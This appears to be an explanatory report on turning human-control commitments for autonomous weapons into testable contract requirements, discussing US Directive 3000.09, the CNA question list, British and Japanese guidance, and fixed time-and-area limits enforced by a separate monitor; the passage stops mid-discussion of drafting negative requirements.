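# Writing Testable Human-Control Requirements into Contracts for Autonomous Weapons

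## How weapons are bought and what makes a requirement testable

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Armed forces have owned weapons that can operate this way for decades. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) lists the Aegis combat system on US Navy ships and the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles among those whose level of autonomy can be adjusted.

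Governments that buy autonomous weapons promise that people will keep control over them. Roughly, this means that people can decide, limit, supervise and stop the weapon's use of force. US policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while campaigners want "meaningful human control", which Bloomberg News described in June 2026 as a much stronger safeguard.

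A weapons company works from a contract, and a buyer can generally reject the finished product only on grounds stated in that contract. People disagree about whether human control can be a requirement that a supplier passes or fails. Some want the contract to specify it in detail. Others prefer hard limits on the machine, such as where and for how long it may fly, and a third group trusts commanders and field trials more than paperwork. Much of the argument depends on how military purchasing works and on its vocabulary.

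### From a need to a delivered weapon

Suppose an army decides that its brigades cannot stop armoured vehicles beyond the range of their current missiles. It chooses a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area looking for a target, and dives into it. The operator marks out a square 5 km on a side, and the munition searches it for armoured vehicles for at most 30 minutes, cruising at 30 m/s. One operator supervises four munitions at once.

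At cruising speed, this hypothetical weapon crosses the square in under three minutes, and it can fly 54 km before its time runs out. An operator who divides attention evenly has 15 seconds in each minute for each munition. Each munition flies 1,350 m during the other 45 seconds, while the operator is attending to the others.

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides a typical military purchase into six phases. The army first assesses its operational need, here the armoured vehicles it cannot reach. Its staff and engineers then write a technical specification covering range, endurance, weather and what the operator's screen must show. In the third phase the army looks at possible suppliers and invites tenders, and in the fourth it evaluates the bids, negotiates and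 picks a winner. Once the contract is signed, the supplier builds and delivers the weapon while both sides test it, and the army formally accepts it if the results meet the contract. The last phase is a review. The army usually has to fix, at its own expense, any fault that appears after acceptance and that the contract does not cover.

The specification phase matters most for human control. Goussac and Boulanin describe the military's task in this phase as writing "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before it invites bids. They want principles of responsible behaviour considered then, so that they don't have to be retrofitted. The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which risks and failures.

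The same report points out that with software and AI these phases often overlap and repeat, and that the traditional cycle suits large hardware such as the F-35 fighter, which planners conceived in the mid-1990s and which first arrived in 2011. Few armies will wait that long for a drone. In the United States, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. The project is to prototype a buying process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and stresses rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its two leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the department buys in quantity, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous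 Warfare* reported. Under that model, buyers would learn from use some of what they once specified in advance. The department would presumably still pay its suppliers under some written agreement, which could include terms on human control.

### Requirements and tests

A requirement states what the delivered system must or must not do. Contracts usually express it as a shall statement, such as "The munition shall transmit its position once a second." The word "shall" marks an obligation, whereas the buyer can do little to enforce a sentence elsewhere in the document about what the army hopes for. A shall statement can also be a negative requirement, which forbids something, such as "The munition shall not attack outside the square." Negative requirements are hard to test because no number of flights without a violation can prove that one will never happen.

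Many requirements set two values: a threshold, which the system must meet, and an objective, which is the better value the buyer would like. The army might set a threshold of 5 seconds and an objective of 2 seconds for the delay between an operator's order to break off and the munition turning away. At cruising speed, the munition flies 90 m in the 3 seconds between those values.

A few requirements rank as key performance parameters, which means that missing the threshold for any one of them puts the whole programme in question. If an army gives this rank to range but not to the break-off delay, a programme manager who is late and over budget can accept a longer delay to protect the range.

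People often confuse verification with validation. Verification checks that the system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it serves its purpose in real use. A munition might pass verification by turning away within 5 seconds of every order to do so on the test range. It would still fail validation if a tired operator watching four video feeds rarely noticed in time that an order was needed.

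Developmental testing happens while engineers can still change the design. They test the weapon on instrumented ranges and in simulators, often varying one condition at a time. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the weapon in realistic conditions, preferably with someone playing a clever enemy. Verification relies mostly on developmental tests, and validation on operational ones. Large US programmes usually run the main operational test on early production units that the government has already agreed to buy. A weakness that appears only when soldiers use the weapon may therefore be found after the buyer has lost much of the bargaining power it needs to hold the supplier to account.

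### The legal review

Lawyers as well as engineers examine new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no method for the review and does not oblige states to publish the result. Britain and Japan are parties to the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, and reviews its weapons under Pentagon policy instead.

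The legal opinion from an Article 36 review depends on test results. A lawyer needs error rates to judge whether the munition can tell a tank from a tractor, and those rates mean little without the test conditions. The contract determines whether the supplier must hand over that evidence. A Hegseth memorandum of September 2026 on counter-drone weapons calls for legal reviews within 10 days of the reviewers' receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Reviewers would hardly have time to produce missing test evidence within that deadline.

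### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists often sort weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in.

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), generally known as Directive 3000.09, uses none of these phrases. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, and the operator-supervised kind lets a person intervene and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. These categories match the loop phrases only roughly, because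 the phrases don't distinguish between who picks the target and who can call off the attack. A homing missile that nobody can recall still counts as semi-autonomous if its operator picked the target, so a human "in the loop" at launch may be unable to stop the attack afterwards.

The hypothetical munition is an autonomous weapon under the directive's glossary, which counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. An operator who sends the munition to look for armoured vehicles in a square has named only a class of target. The munition is also operator-supervised if the operator can actually stop it.

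Even officials can get this policy wrong. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who then handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. He was "simply wrong", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The policy was revised in 2023, after that piece appeared, but the revision did not add such a rule.

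The confusion persists. Bloomberg News found in 2026 that revised US targeting doctrine foresees a move from "human in the loop" systems to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". When asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but did not say which decisions are critical. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap. A contract that promised "a human on the loop" would be open to all of this disagreement.

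### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It binds the department's own organisations, so its terms apply to a supplier only if officials copy or translate them into a contract. Its central rule is that designs must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

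The glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "operator", but not "appropriate". The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy, noted that the 2023 text again left the phrase unclarified. Supporters of the wording value the room it leaves for different weapons and missions. But it creates a problem for suppliers, because two honest engineers could look at the same control station and disagree about whether it complies, and no measurement would settle the matter.

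Other parts of the Department of Defense text are closer to being testable. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only time, and the 2023 version added the limit on area. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, reads the new passage as barring the department from fielding weapons without bounds in time and space. He also noticed that the drafters had loosened the wording around it. In 2012 testing and training had to "ensure" such behaviour, and now they must "provide sufficient confidence" in it. For an engineer that may be an improvement, because no test programme can ensure anything and statisticians can at least quantify confidence, but the directive gives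 no figure for "sufficient".

Testers also can't check a weapon against a commander's intention until someone turns that intention into values the weapon can store. For the munition, those values are the corners of a square and a number of minutes.

The directive's rules for the operator's controls are also only partly testable. The interface must be "readily understandable" to trained operators, the system must give transparent feedback on its status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A tester can confirm that an off switch works, but testing whether an interface is "readily understandable" requires participants, a task and a pass mark, and the directive specifies none of these.

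Senior officials review many autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The first review covers the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second, the services must have demonstrated that the weapon, its interface and its training allow appropriate human judgment, and the legal review must be complete. An approved weapon may have to repeat both reviews if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

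Some weapons are exempt from this process, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people. The hypothetical munition goes out to search for targets, so it would need both approvals unless the deputy secretary of defense waived them for urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon, so the public has little idea what reviewers have accepted as "appropriate".

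The Department of Defense text requires the research chief to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for everything in these weapons except the AI. The research chief must work with the chief digital and AI officer to turn the department's AI ethics principles into such requirements. Those principles include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The chief digital and AI officer also sets policy on what counts as testable.

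There is little evidence of how far this work has got, and it is not very encouraging. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The survey does not measure compliance with Directive 3000.09, because the tenets come from a separate 2021 memo, not all ten projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage. But it suggests that principles often do not make it into requirements documents.

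### Whether a newer text exists

The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but searches of public sources up to early December 2026 found no updated text, though the department may have finished one without releasing it. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest public one, and AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) treated it as current policy when the memorandum came out.

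The memorandum gives some indication of where policy is heading. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. This is more specific than "appropriate" because it names two abilities, but it sets no level for either. The memorandum also favours contract clauses, though for a different purpose, which is to stop suppliers from disabling or altering AI that troops depend on.

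A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" deadline. Gallego (2026) wrote that it raised serious questions about whether officials had analysed the risks to US troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly-fire incidents. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers a Senate panel's backing for separate rules on autonomous weapons. A contract signed now could outlast the policy behind it by many years. This is a reason to write the required behaviour into the contract, because if the contract only cited the directive, the supplier's duties would depend on a text under revision.

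### The parts of a testable criterion

A testable criterion has seven parts. It names an actor, which may be the munition, the control station, or the operator together with both, and describes a behaviour that an observer could see or record. It states the operating conditions, including terrain, weather, targets, jamming and anything else that might change the result. It gives a measure, such as seconds or metres, and a threshold on that measure. It sets a confidence level, which is how sure the buyer wants to be that a pass was not luck. It also specifies the method of checking, so that buyer and supplier agree on the trial before it takes place.

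A drafter in a hurry might simply lift the directive's language: "The system shall allow operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Compare a clause on one small piece of human control, the munition's time limit:

> If it has not attacked, the munition shall disarm its warhead no later than 30 minutes after launch in at least 95 per cent of flights, with the operator's radio link cut, satellite navigation jammed and winds of up to 12 m/s. The supplier shall demonstrate this with 90 per cent confidence in live flights with dummy warheads, timed by the test range's own instruments.

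| Part | Clause on "appropriate" judgment | Clause on the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "The system", extent unclear | The munition |
| Behaviour | Allowing judgment | Disarming the warhead |
| Operating conditions | None | No attack made, link cut, navigation jammed, wind up to 12 m/s |
| Measure | None | Minutes from launch to disarming, and share of flights on time |
| Threshold | "Appropriate" | 30 minutes, in 95 per cent of flights |
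| Confidence level | None | 90 per cent |
| Method of checking | None | Live flights with dummy warheads, timed by the range |

Newcomers tend to overlook the confidence level, which largely determines the cost of testing. A munition that fails to disarm on time in one flight out of five would still succeed in ten flights out of ten about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10 = 0.107). To show 95 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence, the supplier needs enough flights that a munition no better than 95 per cent reliable would pass them all at most one time in ten. That takes at least 45 flights, since 0.95^45 is just under 0.10. If one flight fails, the supplier needs 77 flights in total, with no further failures. If the army cannot accept one late disarming in twenty and requires 99 per cent reliability at the same confidence level, the supplier needs 230 flights without a failure.

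A munition could satisfy the time-limit clause and still hit an ambulance in the twelfth minute. The clause also doesn't require the operator to understand what the munition is about to do. Covering these gaps takes further clauses, some of them much harder to write.

Engineering alone cannot produce the 95 per cent figure either, because it depends on how much risk the buyer will accept. The buyer has to decide that before the tender goes out. The Department of Defense makes its research chief responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but the directive contains no such number. Goussac and Boulanin urge governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols, so that companies can design to them from the start.

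## The case for writing human control into the contract

Engineers decide much of what an operator can do before any operator touches the weapon. Suppose the maker of the loitering munition saves weight by fitting a radio that can transmit but not receive. The operator can watch the munition's video but cannot call off its attack, and no order, training course or rule of engagement will change that. Similarly, if a control station shows only one video feed, an operator of four munitions can watch only one at a time. If the army had asked for two-way communication in the tender, the supplier could have picked a different radio.

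Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company and a reserve officer in the German armed forces, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that governments should use their leverage as buyers now and not wait for new treaties. Companies choose the training data, software architecture and means of human oversight early in development, and changing them later is often difficult and costly. Goussac and Boulanin point out that buyers also decide on upgrades, maintenance and training during procurement. The contract therefore affects human control for as long as the weapon stays in service.

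Oversight also adds to a weapon's price, through things like a two-way radio, a better screen and months of trials with real operators. If the army scores bids only on cost, delivery date and range, a company that pays for these things will tend to lose to one that doesn't. Allenhöfer would make compliance with international humanitarian law mandatory, broken down into verifiable criteria, and the army would exclude any bid that failed. Explainability, traceability, robustness and auditability would earn extra points. But a cheap bid can win without the extra points, so an army that considers some part of human control indispensable has to make it mandatory.

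A contract also gives the buyer a way to enforce its requirements. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) wrote *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* for the US Navy at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), the Navy's federally funded research centre. They note that the Pentagon spent years "requiring" its organisations to share data, without success, and conclude that policy seldom works without a credible means of enforcement. They argue that a requirement in an acquisition document becomes part of a legally enforceable contract and that "generally, if the requirement is not met, the vendor is not paid", though they acknowledge that the government sometimes grants relief when the cause is beyond the vendor's control.

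Contract terms can also avoid the dispute over whether to require "appropriate" human judgment or "meaningful" human control. Stumborg and colleagues take no side in it because nobody can measure either adjective. A general who prefers the first phrase and a campaigner who prefers the second could still agree that a munition must not launch without a working link to its operator, though they might still disagree about whether anyone should buy it.

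### From 200 documents to a list of requirements

The CNA study offers the most detailed public method for writing such terms. Its sponsors supplied a starting list of topics from Pentagon experts, but the team built its own from published documents. The team read almost 200, including national AI strategies, military targeting doctrine, work on self-driving cars and automated loan decisions, and papers by groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. It also included facial recognition because software that picks one face out of a crowd does much the same job as software that picks a target.

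The analysts copied every concern they found into a spreadsheet, which came to 4,641 entries. They removed duplicates, then deleted concerns that autonomy does not introduce, concerns that are neither legal nor ethical, and concerns that nobody could measure, test or otherwise act on. They split entries that contained more than one thought. This left 565 entries, which they phrased as questions and sorted into 13 groups:

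- common terminology
- legal accountability
- the degree of autonomy
- whether autonomy is necessary
- command and control
- protected people and objects
- records of development
- records of operations
- teamwork between people and machines
- testing
- training
- the duration and area of a mission
- civil and natural rights

The team did not rank the questions. How often a concern appears in the literature is a poor guide to its importance. Only two of the documents, for example, mentioned recognising an act of surrender. The team then sent the list to Defense Department specialists who review, test or introduce autonomous systems. Some of them objected to questions that contradicted their own organisation's position. The team kept those questions because the list was meant to collect everyone's concerns, and recommended that the Pentagon settle the conflicts later. A buyer therefore cannot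 treat the list as an agreed standard.

A programme manager would first remove any questions on the list that do not apply to the weapon. For the loitering munition, the manager would drop most of the civil rights questions, because they deal with subjects like credit, housing and personal data. Stumborg and colleagues concede that detailed operational logs may be impossible on disposable systems, so the manager might drop the questions about logs too. The manager would then turn the remaining questions into "shall" statements, so that "Can the system do this?" becomes "The system shall do this."

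Finally, the manager sorts the statements into thresholds, which the study calls "must have", and objectives, which are "nice to have". If the budget cannot cover a threshold, the manager must find more money, relax the requirement and accept the risk, or stop the programme. The CNA method mostly treats each requirement as either a threshold or an objective, instead of setting a threshold value and an objective value on the same measure, because most of its questions can only be answered yes or no.

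### A duty on the machine

At the time of the study by Stumborg and colleagues, every US defence acquisition had four mandatory key performance parameters. They propose a fifth for autonomous systems, the "presence of ethical use enablers". An enabler is a technology that helps people use the system lawfully and ethically, such as software that recognises protected symbols or a warning that the system has malfunctioned.

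The authors admit that the name is cumbersome, but they chose it because they believe a machine cannot be ethical, although people can use it ethically. The acquisition system places requirements on machines, while the armed services' personnel systems set the knowledge, skills and abilities that operators and commanders need. A parameter for "ethical use", which the authors call "nonsensical and not executable", would make the supplier answer for the conduct of a commander it neither employs nor trains. For example, a supplier that guarantees a warning will sound can't also guarantee that anyone will act on it.

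The word "presence" is too weak, though, because a munition whose software recognises protected symbols only half the time still has that enabler present. Under the Pentagon's definition, a key performance parameter must be measurable and testable, so each enabler also needs a required level of performance, and the list includes few of these.

The commander inherits whatever risk the manager leaves in the design. The study proposes that commanders and their legal advisers go through the same questions before an operation, like a pilot's pre-flight checklist. By then, a manager worried about cost and schedule would have decided, in consultation with oversight boards, which risks to leave in. Written thresholds would at least leave a record of those decisions.

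### What Britain and Japan ask of suppliers

Goussac and Boulanin call for governments to publish error rates, confidence thresholds and test protocols, which could also reduce the time officials spend going back and forth with suppliers over documents. They want governments to test suppliers' claims themselves or hire trusted outsiders to do it, since "demanding assurances is not the same as independently verifying them". They propose no figures themselves, and they acknowledge obstacles, including AI models that are hard to inspect, trade secrets, and software that keeps changing after the specification is finished.

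Britain has partly done this. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, separates what projects "must" do from what they "should" do. It says British policy is grounded in "meaningful human control", exercised through human involvement that suits the context, but it sets no measure for either. The directive is addressed to ministry staff, so most of its requirements reach companies through contracts. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, suppliers have to demonstrate competence and provide assurance for their AI products, including where the data came from and whether the product complies with ministry policies. Burges Salmon also explains that a later ministry handbook for industry points suppliers towards evidence about the whole system, not just the model. By that standard, a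 high score on stored photographs of tanks would not be enough for the loitering munition.

Several of the directive's compulsory parts are useful for writing testable criteria. Projects must analyse which functions belong to people and which to the AI, to show that humans remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. They must also state the operating context and write requirements for the human side of the system "with associated acceptance criteria", so somebody has to decide what counts as a pass. But the UK Ministry of Defence only recommends that projects state how testers will verify each requirement and include meaningful measures of acceptable performance. In its cover note, the ministry describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A project that can't yet comply should understand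 the risk and plan a route to compliance.

JSP 936 also identifies a technical problem that drafting cannot remove. In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement to the detailed instructions that carry it out, and back. With machine learning, they often cannot. No particular line of code makes the munition recognise a tank, because it learns to do so from examples. The ministry therefore requires projects to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement.

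The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, says it cannot yet prescribe a solution to such problems "without architectural mitigation", which roughly means designing the rest of the system to contain the AI's mistakes. A contract can still specify what the munition does, but the buyer will have to rely more on trials and less on inspecting code.

Japan focuses on deciding whether a project may proceed. Under the Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), officials first ask whether the AI's output affects any destructive function. If it does, they carry out a legal and policy review before the project begins. They cancel projects that fail, including any lethal autonomous weapon that would operate "completely without human involvement". Projects that pass count as high-risk and face technical reviews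 before they start and before design approval, testing and operational use.

The technical reviewers check the design against seven requirements. They ask whether it allows "appropriate timing and degree of operator involvement and control", whether it discourages operators from relying too much on the AI, and who is accountable within the development organisation, including companies. None of the questions has a numerical pass mark, and bias need only stay within "an acceptable level". Japan's Ministry of Defense says it wants to give companies predictability, but while a company can predict what reviewers will ask and when, it can't predict how well its system has to perform.

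Formally, the reviewers examine the ministry's project office, not the company. According to The Japan Times, the guideline's effectiveness will depend partly on how much proprietary AI data companies disclose, and objectivity is a challenge because ministry officials do the screening. A contract could help with disclosure by listing the data the supplier must hand over.

Japan thus has firmer stopping points, while Britain gives more guidance on writing and verifying requirements. Both leave individual projects to set the numbers.

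These approaches also assume that the buyer has time to write a specification before the supplier builds anything, which is increasingly untrue. Ukrainian units can order from an online market of more than 1,000 products run by Brave1, a government-backed platform. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, launched in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Britain now prefers to field a minimum version quickly and improve it later. Goussac and Boulanin struggled to determine how governments were fitting their commitments on responsible AI into these faster processes. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) observes that faster buying alone does not address the distinctive features of AI, and recommends redesigning the contracts.

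Supporters of contract terms can reasonably reply that a government that can't write a specification for every purchase can still set pass-or-fail conditions for entering the catalogue. Products that Brave1 funds or lists reportedly go through a legal and ethical review already, although few details are public. For weapons that change after delivery, Allenhöfer would bind the manufacturer to repeated legal reviews and to any changes those reviews require.

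### The Red Cross example

The CNA study gives one worked example of turning a question into a contract requirement. The question of whether the system can recognise protective symbols in war becomes a requirement that it "shall recognize symbols that designate persons and objects protected from the use of force", with the Red Cross and Red Crescent as examples.

A supplier could meet this requirement with a demonstration in a car park, because it gives no range, visibility, error rate or confidence level. The words "such as" leave the list of symbols open. The munition does not have to do anything once it has recognised a symbol, so it could identify an ambulance correctly and then attack it. Software could also meet the requirement by labelling every vehicle as protected, since it would then never miss a red cross.

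Range alone can determine the result. If the munition's camera produces an image 1,280 pixels wide and covers an angle of 20 degrees, the image spans about 353 m of ground at 1 km (2 × 1,000 × tan 10°). Each pixel then covers 28 cm, so an emblem 1 m across is less than four pixels wide, which is barely enough to show that a cross has arms. At 300 m the same emblem is about twelve pixels wide, which gives the software much more detail, but at cruising speed the munition is then only 10 seconds from the vehicle.

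A complete criterion might read as follows, with figures invented for illustration:

> In at least 99 per cent of approaches to a vehicle carrying a red cross, red crescent or red crystal at least 1 m across on a white background, the munition shall classify the vehicle as protected before coming within 300 m of it and shall not attack it. The munition shall classify no more than 5 per cent of unmarked armoured vehicles as protected. Both limits apply in daylight, with visibility of at least 5 km and with mud or netting covering up to a quarter of the emblem. The supplier shall demonstrate each limit with 90 per cent confidence in live approaches with dummy warheads. The buyer shall choose the vehicles, emblems and approach angles and shall not disclose them beforehand.

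Testing this would take at least 230 approaches to marked vehicles without a failure and another 45 to unmarked ones without a false alarm. If the army wanted the 99 per cent figure to hold separately for emblems on roofs and emblems on doors, it would need at least 460 approaches to marked vehicles, 230 for each position.

The new version allows one attack on a marked vehicle per hundred approaches. That figure would be uncomfortable for a minister to defend, but the original sentence did not reduce the risk, and a buyer who signed it would not know whether the true figure was one in a hundred or one in three. Once the number is written down, someone with authority has to accept it, reject it or pay for a better weapon.

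The criterion still has gaps. It does not cover night, when a thermal camera may not show a painted emblem, so the army would have to write another clause or forbid night attacks. It does not protect an ambulance whose crew has removed or covered the emblem, although the law still does. An enemy could also illegally paint a red cross on a tank. More fundamentally, the example has little to do with human control, because the munition could meet the criterion with nobody at the control station.

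### Which questions become requirements

Stumborg and colleagues say that each of their questions can be "easily modified" into a shall statement, which is nearly true as far as the grammar goes. The table restates six of the questions for the loitering munition.

| Subject | Converted statement | Can a tester settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The munition shall not start operating without a link to an operator. | Yes. Cut the link and try to launch. |
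| Handover | The munition shall accept a change of control only from an authorised operator. | Yes. Send requests with false credentials. |
| False alarms | The rate of false positives shall stay below an agreed value. | Yes, once the buyer sets the value and the conditions. |
| Communications | The link shall be reliable enough for the accountable person to remain accountable. | Only after the buyer replaces "enough" with figures, such as the share of messages that may fail. |
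| Judgment | The munition shall allow human judgment in every phase of the operation. | No. Two testers could watch the same trial and disagree. |
| Intentions | The munition shall distinguish hostile intentions from benign ones. | No. A camera records behaviour, and intentions have to be guessed from it. |

The statements on launch, handover and false alarms are testable because each describes something a tester can make happen and then observe. Some of the questions on time and area, on stopping a weapon and on operational logs could be turned into testable requirements just as easily. The statement on judgment adds a "shall" but is no clearer than the directive's wording. The statement on intentions describes a technology that does not yet exist in a dependable form. Stumborg and colleagues themselves say it would probably need extensive basic research, so a company that signed the requirement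 would be promising the results of that research.

Mechanically converting questions into requirements can also reverse a question's purpose. One item asks whether the system can engage a newly discovered, unlisted target without validation from a human operator. Anyone worried about human control would hope the answer is no, but replacing "can" with "shall" would oblige the supplier to build a weapon that attacks such targets without that validation. Another item asks whether the system can detect that an operator is under too much stress and then take decisions that would normally need human oversight. The list of questions does not indicate whether this ability is a danger or a feature, so the drafter has to decide what the army wants before choosing between "shall" and "shall not".

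Many other questions concern people the supplier does not control. One is whether commanders know the system's technical limits. A contract can require the supplier to provide a course, a manual and a simulator, but the army decides who attends and who gets a command. Another is whether the operation could go ahead without an autonomous weapon, which the army ought to answer before it invites bids.

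The study also suggests that the Pentagon stop trying to define vague words and instead choose a set of questions whose answers would show whether a system meets them. This could be more useful than the conversion itself. A system might qualify as "traceable", for instance, once an engineer could answer yes to all 53 questions about records of its development. An inspector could check most of the answers by looking at documents, although the study acknowledges that a few of the questions contain vague words of their own, such as "suspect".

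The checklist risks replacing the principle. Under the Pentagon's principle of traceability, relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, but a complete set of files does not prove that anyone has understood them. Still, the approach suits human control rather well when applied to one weapon at a time. The army could declare that, for a particular munition in particular conditions, "appropriate" judgment means passing a specified set of tests. Critics could then debate the tests, which would be more productive than debating the meaning of "appropriate".

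No programme is publicly known to have adopted the CNA scheme, but some may have done so privately, since weapon requirements are often not public. The study reports no trial of the method on a real purchase. Stumborg and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet put forward a weapon that needed senior review under Directive 3000.09, so they would have had no obvious candidate for a trial.

The nearest precedent Goussac and Boulanin cite is a Pentagon request for proposals on preparing data for AI, which required contractors to show how their products "address or instantiate" the department's ethical principles but left each bidder to work out how to show this. A Pentagon plan of June 2022 called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies for systems that the department cannot use in line with its principles. Almost four years later, Goussac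 and Boulanin still found it unclear how such guidance would work in a purchase on Replicator's timetable.

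## The case for fixed limits on the machine, such as time and area

The Red Cross criterion takes a paragraph to cover one behaviour towards one kind of marked vehicle in daylight. A munition trained on examples will meet thousands of other situations, and its designers can't write down beforehand what it will do in each. Some engineers therefore think buyers should put less effort into describing good behaviour and more into a short list of things the weapon must never do, such as attack outside a set area or after a set time. The supplier could then keep improving the learned software while the limits stayed the same.

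### From a hazard to a prohibition

In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue for fixed limits on uncrewed undersea vehicles. Fasano is a US Navy commander and Silva a civilian submarine engineer. Satellite links don't reach the vehicles under water and acoustic links are slow and intermittent, so an operator can't step in quickly when the software does something unexpected. They argue that military purchasing developed around machines that engineers could specify completely and test before delivery. Learned software is harder to specify and test this way because its behaviour can change when engineers retrain it or when it operates in an unfamiliar environment.

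Fasano and Silva propose negative requirements, which they define as prohibitions that hold "under any conditions". Most programmes already have such prohibitions but tend to leave them in safety analyses, policy guidance and operators' procedures, where they do not bind the supplier. Fasano and Silva would put them in the formal requirements and track them alongside cost, schedule and performance.

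The team first collects hazards from safety analyses, cyber threat assessments, legal reviews and rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. It then ties each "shall not" statement to a hazard and records which part of the design enforces the statement and which test checks it. For example, jamming could push the loitering munition off course with its warhead armed, so the contract would prohibit it from carrying an armed warhead outside the square. The navigation unit and the fuze would enforce this prohibition, and flights under jamming would test it. If a manager later wanted to drop the prohibition to save money, the record would show which hazard would return.

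Fasano and Silva also propose splitting the software in two. One part plans the mission and chooses actions, and a second part, which they call a sidecar, monitors those choices and blocks any that break a prohibition. They suggest buying the sidecar under a separate line of the contract, or from a different company, because a supplier judged on mission performance has a reason to loosen the limits. Engineers would test the mission software against the same prohibitions each time they retrain it, so the buyer could accept frequent updates without renegotiating what counts as a pass.

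The study presents a conceptual framework and contains no test results. Its worked example follows an imaginary, unarmed surveillance vehicle through the stages of a purchase, and the study states that the framework has not been validated on a real programme. It therefore offers no evidence of how often a sidecar would stop a forbidden action, or what one would cost. An undersea vehicle can also often stop or surface when something goes wrong, whereas a munition travelling at 30 m/s has to keep flying or come down somewhere.

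The authors also want the sidecar to hold rules of engagement, legal restrictions and ethical boundaries as executable logic, which they describe as "delegated human judgment". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) rejects the idea that software can make some of these judgments. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who means to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft, while one who acts for personal gain is not, but a camera might record the same scene in both cases.

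Limits on time and position are much easier to code than limits that require the weapon to recognise something, because a clock and a navigation unit can supply the data, so they are the most favourable test of the approach.

### Writing "never" so that someone can test it

Systems engineers' drafting advice seems to count against negative requirements. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), advises against using the word "not" and against unachievable absolutes such as "never" and "100% reliability". This is probably because prohibitions are hard to test.

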